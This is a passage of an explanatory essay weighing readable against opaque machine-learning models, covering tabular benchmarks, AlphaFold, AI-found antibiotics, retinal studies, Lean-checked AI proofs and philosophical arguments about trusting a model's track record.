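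The choice of readable model can matter as much as the choice between readable and opaque. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with a number to predict and 79 with a yes-or-no answer. The order was clear on the numerical tasks. EBMs came first, then a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, and plain linear models were near the bottom. On the yes-or-no tasks, EBMs led only slightly, and most of the other methods overlapped so much that the researchers could not rank them.

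TabArena has the same pattern. Replacing a linear model with an EBM lowers improvability by 22 percentage points when predicting a number, but by only 10 when predicting a category. Comparing a neural network with linear regression is therefore likely to exaggerate the accuracy gap, especially for numerical predictions.

Billa and colleagues also found that GOSDT, which searches for the best whole tree, was slightly less accurate overall on their datasets than ordinary decision trees. It produced much smaller trees, which are easier to read, but took around 100 times as long. The study included no opaque models, so it cannot show how many of the readable models would have been as accurate as opaque ones.

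Another approach is to make neural networks more readable. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) breaks a network's internal signals into separate features and describes each with a short rule, such as being 20 or younger and working no more than 24 hours a week. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features. On seven datasets, the method performed nearly as well as boosted trees in most cases and usually beat logistic regression and single decision trees. But on one large dataset about forest cover, predictions used an average of 115 features. The rules also cover only some of the cases when a feature is active, so they give an incomplete account of the model.

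### Images, language and weather

With images, the loss of accuracy depends on how much of the model has to be readable. In 1998 Yann LeCun and his colleagues reported that a linear classifier, which gives every pixel a weight, misread 12 per cent of the digits in a standard handwriting test, while a neural network designed for images misread just under 1 per cent. A person can inspect the weight on each pixel, but a single pixel means very little, so the linear model is much less accurate without being very readable.

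Researchers lose much less accuracy when they make only a model's last steps readable. Rudin and her colleagues built a classifier that distinguishes 200 bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same basic design, and with some designs it was no less accurate.

In a concept bottleneck model, a network first estimates named features, such as the colour of a wing, and a simple model then predicts the species from those features alone. When Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this on the same birds in 2020, the error rate rose from about 18 per cent to between 20 and 24 per cent, depending on how they trained the model. On X-rays of arthritic knees, the model lost no accuracy. In both approaches, though, a deep network still determines whether the wing is grey or the patch resembles a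 sparrow's head. A person can check whether the result looks right but cannot follow how the network produced it.

Researchers often measure a language model's accuracy by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. On a standard collection of newspaper text, a model based on counts of five-word sequences scores about 141. GPT-3, an early large language model, scored about 20 in 2020. The comparison is not equal, because GPT-3 had trained on vastly more text. But a table of counts can make much less use of extra text than a network can, because most long sequences of words never recur exactly.

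Weather forecasting is an unusual case because the established method is also complex. A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and repeatedly solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Nobody can follow all the steps, but scientists know what each equation represents. A learned model predicts the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in past weather, and its weights have no such meaning.

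The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one in regular operation in February 2025. In July 2025 it added a version that produces a range of possible forecasts. The centre reported improvements of up to 20 per cent on some measures for each. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2024, did better than the centre's physics-based system on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length. Google reported in November 2025 that a successor, WeatherNext 2, beat its own previous model on 99.9 per cent of variables and forecast lengths. Like Elo ratings, the percentages for GenCast and WeatherNext 2 reflect how often one model beat another, but not by how much.

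Weather forecasting still needs physics-based models. The learned models train on decades of past weather that scientists reconstructed with the help of a physics-based model, and AIFS takes its starting conditions from the centre's physics-based system. The physics-based forecasts also have a finer grid. In a comparison released in 2025, the centre's physics-based model outperformed several leading learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which by definition lie outside the range of the learned models' training data.

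### What the scores leave out

A benchmark for tables can fail to reveal the same weakness. Erickson and colleagues restricted TabArena to datasets where a random split is fair, so the test rows resemble the training rows. A hospital that trains a model on last year's patients can't be sure that next year's patients will resemble them.

A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 datasets and includes tests on periods later than the training data or on groups absent from it. In the results that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, Kumo-Tabular still ranks first, but its lead over LightGBM is smaller. Its expected win rate against LightGBM, based on their ratings, is 83 per cent, compared with 96 per cent on TabArena. The two benchmarks' datasets also differ in size and content, so distribution shift may be only part of the reason. The results do not include an EBM.

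There is little evidence that readable models cope better with such changes. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied the models they had trained on the 2022 survey, unchanged, to 430,755 people from 2023. The AUC of every model, readable or opaque, fell by less than 0.002. This was a mild test, because the new data came from the same survey in the same country a year later. When Billa and colleagues made their test data differ from the training data, decision trees, though readable, fell in the ranking for numerical tasks, while some simple linear models held up relatively well.

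Leaked information can distort a test even more. The heart survey originally had 39 inputs, including whether a person had been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease and whether they had had a chest scan. Both can follow from a heart attack or its treatment, so they partly reveal the answer the model is supposed to predict. All ten models had an AUC of about 0.89 with these two inputs, about the same as dozens of earlier studies had reported. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

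In that study, the choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. A person reading an EBM could notice that the curve for angina is suspiciously steep and ask when the diagnosis was made. However, the researchers sorted the inputs by leakage risk before fitting any model, so their results do not show that readability helps people find leaks.

The researchers did test whether people can correct a readable model once they know about a fault. With a single cut-off for everyone, the EBM detected 75 per cent of the women who had had a heart attack and 89 per cent of the men. They edited the parts of the model that involved sex and adjusted its baseline for each group, which cut the average gap from 13 percentage points to 1. But they got almost the same result for XGBoost, an opaque boosted-tree model, by setting separate cut-offs for men and women or by reweighting the training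 data. The EBM's advantage was that anyone could inspect and reverse the edits.

Benchmarks also do not measure the benefit of correcting the data, because every method receives the same fixed table. Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid suggests that such corrections can help more than a change of algorithm. They do not necessarily favour the readable model, though, because a team could use an EBM to find errors in its records and then train an opaque foundation model on the corrected table.

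## What have opaque models helped to discover?

Researchers have used opaque models to answer questions that no benchmark could have included, because nobody knew the answers. These questions concerned the shapes of proteins, possible antibiotics and open problems in mathematics. Holm defends this use of opaque models in research.

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that the importance of opacity depends on how scientists use a model's output. He relies on an old distinction between discovery, where a scientist comes up with an idea, and justification, where she shows that it is true. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody objects if the experiment supports it. Similarly, if a network only suggests which molecule to test, the evidence comes from the test, so it matters little that nobody understands how the network chose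 the molecule. Opacity matters a great deal when the output is itself the evidence, because people then have to trust the network without a separate test.

In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues used a neural network to help discover a theorem about knots. They trained it to predict a property of knots called the signature from geometric measurements. It did this much better than chance, which suggested a link that mathematicians had not noticed. The researchers worked out which measurements affected the prediction most and guessed a formula connecting them with the signature. The formula held on several large collections of knots, but they then constructed counterexamples to it. They went on to prove a corrected version, and the network's opacity doesn't weaken that result because readers can check the proof without knowing anything about the network.

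### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that after decades of work, experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the positions in human protein chains. AlphaFold 2, a deep network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

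Biologists could test AlphaFold 2 thoroughly because their field had run a blind competition called CASP since 1994. Entrants predict the shapes of proteins while other groups determine them by experiment, and independent assessors compare the two, as *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 scored a total of 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical error in the position of the chain's backbone at 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

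AlphaFold also estimates its own errors. It gives each position in a protein chain a confidence score from 0 to 100. In human proteins, 58 per cent of positions scored above 70, which the developers count as confident, and 36 per cent scored above 90. A low score can indicate that a region has no fixed shape, as is the case for many regions that score below 50. AlphaFold separately estimates the error in how the parts of a protein are positioned relative to one another, because it can predict two halves correctly but get the angle between them wrong.

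These scores are useful but fallible. When Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with raw experimental data in 2023, many matched closely, but some with very high confidence scores had a distorted chain or misplaced parts. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. When a mutation ruins a protein's shape, AlphaFold often still predicts the healthy one. It also struggles with proteins that switch between two shapes. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues ran about 280,000 predictions on seven such proteins from outside the training data, and captured the switch in only one.

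Biologists partly understand why AlphaFold works. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to accompany a mutation in the other as the protein evolves, and the network detects this by comparing related sequences. It also learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, as Rothman (2023) points out in *Starting at Go*. But a correct final shape does not explain how the chain folds into it. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral and colleagues examined the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs produce, to see whether they resemble the stages of real folding. These shapes predicted a protein's folding pathway less well than a trivial rule using features such as the length of the chain. A chemist can look for a place where a drug could bind without knowing how the protein folds, but research on diseases of misfolding probably requires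 that knowledge.

### Antibiotics

Chemists have far more molecules than they can test. A neural network trained on a few thousand laboratory results can score millions of other molecules and narrow them to a short list for testing.

Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues used a neural network to find the antibacterial compound halicin, which they reported in 2020. They trained the network on their measurements of whether 2,335 molecules stopped *E. coli* bacteria from growing, then used it to score about 6,000 compounds that other researchers had already developed as possible drugs. They tested the 99 compounds with the highest scores, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. They also tested the 63 with the lowest scores, and only 2 did. This second test is valuable because it can show whether the network rejected good molecules, which researchers normally don't check.

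Halicin, once a candidate diabetes drug, was the most promising find. It treated infections in mice, and *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* notes that it has a new mechanism and a structure unlike those of known antibiotics. Stokes and colleagues found the mechanism by experiment, not from the network. Halicin disrupts the difference in acidity that bacteria maintain across their membranes. The team then scored more than 107 million further molecules, a number *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry* also gives. They tested only 23, of which 8 worked.

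The search for abaucin, reported in 2023, had a lower success rate. The target was *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that causes drug-resistant infections in hospitals. According to *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, the team screened 7,500 molecules to train the model. They then used it to score about 6,700 others, tested 240 and found nine with strong effects. Abaucin harms few other species, so it could spare a patient's useful bacteria. It also controlled wound infections in mice.

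Felix Wong, Collins and colleagues measured how 39,312 compounds affected *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells, then used their network to predict the effects of 12,076,365 more. To find which part of a molecule a prediction depended on, they took the compounds that looked both effective and safe and had a program trim each one piece by piece to the smallest fragment for which the network still predicted activity. They tested 283 compounds, and those with the fragments were more likely to kill the bacteria than those without. One family of the compounds with these fragments worked against drug-resistant strains in mice.

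*The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* presents this as a case of explaining a network's predictions. The explanation is post hoc, but it avoids Rudin's main complaint about such explanations, that they may not match what the model did. If compounds containing the fragment kill bacteria more often than others do, chemists can use it even if the network relied on something else. But the fragment only narrows their search, and they still need experiments to find out how it works.

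The networks have found promising chemicals but not yet a medicine. None of these compounds had entered a human trial by 2025. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, estimate that around 90 per cent of candidate molecules fail before or during the first phase of trials, because they are toxic or do not work.

### Photographs of the retina

Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google published the retina finding in 2018. They trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on about 13,000 others. The networks identified a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97 and predicted age with an average error of a little over three years. They predicted whether a patient would have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years with an AUC of 0.70. The researchers could easily check the predictions because the patients' records contained the answers.

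The heart-risk result is less of a discovery than it first appears. A standard risk calculator that uses facts such as age, sex and blood pressure had an AUC of 0.72 on the same patients, and adding the network's prediction did not improve that AUC. The network probably got much of its information by estimating things a doctor can ask about or measure, though a photograph might still be a convenient way to collect them.

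The model's predictions of sex were harder to explain. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that influenced the prediction, which highlighted the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the macula, but the maps did not show how these areas differ between the sexes. In 2020 Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues used a conventional formula to predict sex from ordinary measurements of healthy eyes, such as the angles of the vessels and the shape of the disc. The formula had an AUC of about 0.78, so known features accounted for part of the signal.

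In 2023, Parastoo Delavari and colleagues followed up the clues more systematically. They trained their own network and used its heat maps to make 14 guesses about how male and female eyes differ. Nine guesses held up in a second set of photographs, and five of those held up in a third. Men's eyes had longer vessels with more branches and junctions, more of the upper outer part of the retina covered by vessels, and a darker area around the optic disc. The two rounds of testing removed the other nine guesses, which were false or unconfirmed. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been no better than chance at guessing sex from the photographs and did much better afterwards. No one has yet explained why men's and women's eyes differ in these ways.

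### The Unique Games proof

In mathematics, a model's output can itself be the evidence, without anyone having to trust the model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on open problems. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, Subhash Khot's 2002 claim about the difficulty of certain puzzles.

Suppose a puzzle has many variables, each with a value from 0 to 9, and many constraints such as "y is 3 more than x", counting round from 9 to 0. Once x has a value, the constraint allows only one value for y. If all the constraints can hold together, the puzzle is easy, because a solver can try each of the ten values for one variable and follow the constraints from there. This method stops working if even a few constraints have to be broken, because following one of those can make every later value wrong.

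As Fortnow (2026) lists it in *OpenAI Math Collection*, the theorem states that, for any margins ε and δ between 0 and ½, a fast procedure can turn any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a puzzle of this kind. If the 3SAT instance has a solution, some assignment of values satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the puzzle's constraints; otherwise, no assignment satisfies more than a share δ. When both margins are 0.01, which requires more than ten values per variable, at least 99 per cent of the constraints can be satisfied in the first case and at most 1 per cent in the second. A fast program that could tell these two kinds of puzzle apart could therefore also solve 3SAT, which most computer scientists believe no fast program can do.

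The proof comes with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by one of a fixed set of rules. The kernel therefore rejects a bad proof from an opaque model, however convincing it looks. Similarly, anyone can check that 3,607 times 3,803 is 13,717,421 without knowing how somebody found those factors. Duede and Kevin Davey conclude in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) that people can gain mathematical knowledge from a completely opaque machine if they attach a proof checker that automates the kinds of checking people do, even when the proof is too long for anyone to work through.

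People still have to trust the kernel, and Lean's has had at least one bug that threatened its soundness. Running a second, independent checker reduces this risk. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes one that can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library. Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs, can also run a second kernel.

Someone must also confirm that the Lean statement means what the paper claims. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. A false statement can't be proved, but a similar mistake could make a hard theorem trivial. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts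 around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) records that the Unique Games version does state the full theorem, in a development of 475 files.

### What mathematicians learned

Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding a result means making it fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. By that standard, almost nobody understood the Unique Games proof when it came out. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release yet. He quoted his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant, but she could identify its central device, a completely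 new and bizarre code with a test for noise. She had expected a more natural code to work, and thinks one still might.

Moshkovitz at least learned that the conjecture is true, which many of her colleagues had doubted. Others have begun to use tools from the proofs. Xie says the new code's noise rarely changes the answer of an honest solution but exposes a large class of false ones. Xie used a lemma from another manuscript in the release, about circuits with three layers of logic gates, to show that circuits with any fixed number of layers need many gates to solve a certain problem.

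The Komlós conjecture illustrates how people can come to understand a result after an AI has proved it. It holds that any collection of vectors of length at most 1 can be given plus or minus signs so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed constant in absolute value, however many vectors there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts that the first proof, from an AI research agent, was technical and used heavy machinery. It gave a constant of about 7.5, which another AI-assisted proof lowered to about 6.9. Afonso Bandeira found that much of the machinery was unnecessary if the exact constant didn't matter. Karingula and Lovett then found a more elementary proof, which others have since written up for a wider audience.

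Quanta Magazine reports that people also improved on the first historically significant AI proof within weeks. The proof disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* thought the AI proof relied on known tools and taught them less than a proof of the conjecture would have.

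Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about how much a proof is worth if it has been checked but not read. DeMillo and Lipton compare the October release to pollution in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They argue that a theorem becomes shared knowledge only after people have read, criticised and reused it, and that hundreds of unreadable papers use up the attention this requires. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes claims that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this basically an appeal to authority. Silvia De Toffoli and Duede take a similar view of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They value proofs because a reader can in principle go through one alone and see why the theorem holds, without having to trust anybody.

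This is compatible with the earlier argument Duede made with Davey, because knowing that a theorem is true is different from knowing why. Knowing that it is true is enough for a programmer deciding whether to keep looking for a faster algorithm, but a mathematician who wants to prove the next theorem usually needs to know why. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* concedes much of this point by calling three later results raw research data, which outside experts would have to turn into understanding.

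A proof without a Lean version has no such protection. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, though the main conclusions survived revision. In another AI-assisted proof, GPT-6 Pro repaired a major error and three further reviews by AI models found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

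A correct proof can also be a false lead if it isn't new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that the model had found solutions already in the literature. It is also unclear how often the models fail. When OpenAI published ten major results in the summer of 2026, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. This omission makes the model's general ability harder to judge, but it does not weaken a proof that the kernel has accepted. In a drug trial it would be serious, because enough attempts will produce a success by luck.

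### Teaching grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract knowledge from inside a network and teach it to people. In the cases of proofs and retinal photographs, people had learned by working on the outputs. The network, AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal signals that distinguished positions where it played one plan from positions where it played another. They kept the patterns, or concepts, that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples.

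Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations in similar positions, and solved a fresh set of puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The four players' scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 25 to 42, from 33 to 58 and from 38 to 44.

All four improved, but each had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, and the smallest gain was one puzzle. No comparison group studied other positions for the same length of time, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from getting used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to play. The researchers had also discarded concepts that the weaker network could not learn, so the study is evidence that people can learn some of what is encoded in AlphaZero, but it provides little evidence of how much.

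### When checking is expensive

Duede's distinction is most useful when tests are cheap. If a share p of a model's suggestions is right and each test costs c, one confirmed success costs c/p on average. Among top-scoring compounds, the halicin search took about two tests per success and the abaucin search took about 27. Even 27 is acceptable because growing bacteria in a dish is cheap.

In medicine, testing a network's suggestions gets more expensive in the later stages. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) contrasts medicine with parts of mathematics, where people can verify a breakthrough without collecting new data. No one would begin a human trial based on a network's score alone. Companies first test a drug in dishes and in animals, which is cheaper, so by the time they have to pay for a trial and ask patients to take the risk, they have better evidence than the score.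 The network's role is therefore limited to suggesting which drugs to test.

Opaque models become a problem when they are also used to check results. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Software that included machine-learning models identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues checked the patterns by hand and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. Many of the supposed discoveries were known compounds that the software had mistaken for new ones. The model's output was part of the evidence, and specialists took months to find that it was wrong.

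Biologists can use AlphaFold's predictions to plan experiments or as evidence in their own right. A biologist who plans an experiment around one predicted structure will soon discover if it misled her. But DeepMind and its partners have published more than 200 million predictions, and in 2023 Inigo Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues sorted them into about 2.3 million groups of similar shapes to study how proteins evolved. No laboratory will ever check more than a tiny fraction of those structures. The study uses the predictions as evidence, so its readers have to rely on AlphaFold's confidence scores and its record on proteins that people could check. Computational reliabilists think that such a record can be enough to justify trusting the predictions.

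## Is a good track record enough to justify belief?

AlphaFold 2 has done so well in tests that Beisbart thinks people are justified in believing its next prediction will be true, or at least very close to the truth. They don't need to follow the network's calculations, just as a patient doesn't need to know how a drug works. Philosophers disagree about how far this comparison with medicine holds.

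### The argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known version of the comparison with medicine in 2019. Doctors began prescribing aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not discover how it relieves pain until 1971. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century and are still unsure why it works. In such cases the evidence that a treatment works is much better than the evidence for any theory of how it works. London cites Aristotle's similar observation that someone who knows from experience that chicken is healthy may get better results than someone who knows only the theory that light meats are healthy.

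Relying on theory has also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the muscle beneath it, because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Another plausible theory led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. This treatment harmed patients and wasted resources. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because lung cancer and death were more common among people who took them than among those who did not.

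London concludes that when people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation. A less accurate model misses more illnesses or sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests. He therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", unless there is good reason to expect other benefits that make up for the lost accuracy. He also warns that a readable model can mislead people into treating its associations as causes. One model linked a negative cocaine test with a higher risk of hospital readmission, but a doctor can't learn from this how to keep the patient well.

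The mastectomy example supports a narrower conclusion than London's. The surgeons' mistake was trusting an untested theory of disease. A scorecard such as NEWS2 contains no theory of why patients deteriorate, and a hospital can test it on the same records it would use to test a black box. The example is therefore a reason to test every model, readable or not. Whether preferring the readable model is lethal depends on how much less accurate it is. In the American heart survey, an EBM did almost exactly as well as the best model, so preferring it would do very little harm.

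### What makes a process reliable?

Computational reliabilism develops the appeal to a track record into a theory of justified belief. Durán and Formanek proposed it in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) for computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which will probably make a good cup tomorrow if it made one today, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. On this theory, a researcher is justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation even if she cannot follow its steps.

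For Goldman, she doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. That would allow something close to blind trust, so Durán and Formanek add a requirement. Anyone who calls a simulation reliable must give reasons, which can be of four kinds:

- **Verification and validation:** the program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements.
- **Robustness:** several models with different structures give the same result.
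- **History:** the methods used to build the program have succeeded elsewhere, and people have abandoned the ones that failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the program sound. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

These checks must be reliable too. A simulation that needs random numbers, for example, is only as reliable as the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

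Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine an opaque program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and they argue that staff are justified in believing a dose is right if they have good evidence that the program is reliable. A second program that explained the first would not remove the problem, because staff would then need a reason to trust the explanation. This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations alone, and Rudin makes a similar one. But it does not count against a dosing formula that staff can read directly, which is what Rudin recommends.

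Durán and Jongsma do not think that a justified belief settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable program detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors who believe the prediction and are trying to be safe may still act differently. One gives antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

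In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that high accuracy is not enough to make a program reliable either. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.954. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán replies that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal on the basis of their facial features. Crime depends on laws and social conditions, which the network did not account for. Besides technical performance, he therefore considers whether a model fits established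 scientific knowledge and whether its results survive criticism by other researchers.

The photographs also had a simpler problem. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that the pictures of criminals came from the police, while the pictures of non-criminals came from the internet, where people tend to post flattering photographs. The network may have learned to detect a slight smile. If so, its AUC measured how well it could tell the two collections of pictures apart. Testing the network with random labels could not reveal this shortcut, because randomizing the labels also broke the link between a picture's label and its source.

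Durán's demand that a model fit established science could go too far. It would have counted against the network that identified sex from retinal photographs, even though patients' records confirmed its answers. Those records were much stronger evidence for the network than the lack of a theory was against it. A poor fit with existing knowledge is a good reason to test a model more rigorously, but it is a reason to reject the model only when the tests are weak.

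### Is interpretability the real goal?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake. *Shaking up the dogma*, by Grote and Buchholz, cites her on the purposes it is meant to serve, such as justifying a model's output, detecting bias, and reconciling the output with human reasoning. Krishnan thinks people can often achieve these in other ways. A bank can justify its use of a model by testing it on past loans and look for bias by comparing error rates between groups. A doctor who disagrees with a model can order another test.

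The heart survey gives her some support, because its researchers could correct a bias against women almost as well in an opaque model as in a readable one.

Krishnan's argument is weaker for faults that nobody suspects. A bank compares error rates between men and women because it knows that lending can be unfair to women. It probably won't think to check the error rate for forms typed by a particular clerk. Reading a model can reveal such faults, as it did for Rudin's team in New York. Krishnan could answer that people can also find them by exploring the data. Reading the model would then be one useful method among several, and its value would depend on how many faults the other methods miss.

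### Which cases does the record cover?

A track record is evidence about cases like those in the test, but it can be hard to say which cases are alike. Suppose the chemotherapy program gave the right dose to 9,800 of 10,000 past patients. One hundred of the 10,000 had failing kidneys, and the program was right for only 60 of them. Its overall success rate is 98 per cent, but a doctor whose patient has failing kidneys should expect a rate of 60 per cent.

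The patient may also be over 80 and taking a drug that interacts with the treatment. Perhaps only ten past patients had all three characteristics. Even if the program was right for all ten, this is weak evidence, since a program with an error rate of 26 per cent has a one in twenty chance of doing as well. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Every patient belongs to many groups with different success rates, and the groups whose members most resemble the patient usually contain the fewest cases.

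AlphaFold 2 has the same problem. Its excellent overall record is a poor guide to its accuracy on proteins that switch between two shapes, which the model often gets wrong. A biologist should not rely on the overall record if she knows her protein switches, but often she won't know whether it does.

Durán defines reliability as a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. This is better than just counting past successes, but people still need to decide what range is appropriate and find evidence that the tendency holds throughout it. London's proposals are more practical. He would treat a model like a drug that regulators approve only for certain conditions. Developers would test it on varied datasets, look for the circumstances in which it fails, and discourage people from using it for unapproved purposes.

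In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A readable model showed that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, and the researchers feared that their more accurate neural network had learned the same pattern. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described the case in 2015, preferred a readable model in which they could correct the effect of asthma. London replies that a model with this pattern correctly predicts who dies under normal care, so it could help a hospital find patients who need more than normal care. The danger comes from using it for a different purpose, such as deciding which patients can safely go home.

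London is right that the model answered one question accurately but was dangerous to use for another. But in this case people noticed the difference because they could read a model. In a test on past records, the network would have scored better for having learned the pattern. A trial using the network to decide who went home might have exposed the problem, but only by putting asthma patients at risk.

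Readable models have the reference-class problem too. A doctor who can see that a scorecard gives 2 points for age still doesn't know whether 2 is the right number at her hospital. But she can see whether the scorecard uses kidney function. With an opaque model, she may not know which differences between patients affect the output, so she will find it harder to guess where the model's track record will stop applying.

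### How far does the comparison with drugs hold?

Aspirin works through body chemistry, which is much the same in every hospital and changes very slowly, whereas a pattern learned by a model may depend on habits that can change suddenly. For example, negative cocaine tests may be linked to readmission because doctors order the test only for certain patients. If the hospital started testing everyone, a negative result would no longer identify those patients, and the model's predictions could get worse even though the patients' biology hadn't changed.

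This difference is one of degree. Antibiotics also lose effectiveness as bacteria become resistant, and London notes that ordinary patients often differ from those in drug trials. A hospital can also retest a model on last month's patients, which is much quicker than repeating a drug trial, though some of those patients may already have been harmed by the model's errors. Some learned patterns are as stable as any drug's effect, such as the regularities in chemistry and evolution that AlphaFold 2 relies on, which do not depend on how a laboratory keeps its records. The comparison with drugs therefore fits AlphaFold 2 much better than it fits a model trained on hospital paperwork.

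A drug's track record also depends less on whether its user understands it than an AI model's does. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilists should assess the person and the machine together. They describe a rescue robot that labels an object in its camera view "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while an engineer who knows the robot's weaknesses will be more careful, so the same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable beliefs in another. The robot can also map radiation, but its developers designed the map for solid sources. A police officer who doesn't know this could misread the map in a laboratory where the source isn't solid.

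Schmidt and Blatt add that the reliability required depends on what is at stake. They adapt an example in which a man drives past his bank on a Friday, sees a long queue and decides to make his deposit the next day, because he remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. His memory is good enough if a late deposit would mean a small fine, but he should check the opening hours if it would be disastrous. Similarly, a 2 per cent error rate might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for chemotherapy. An average can also hide rare but very serious errors, a point Durán credits to Humphreys.

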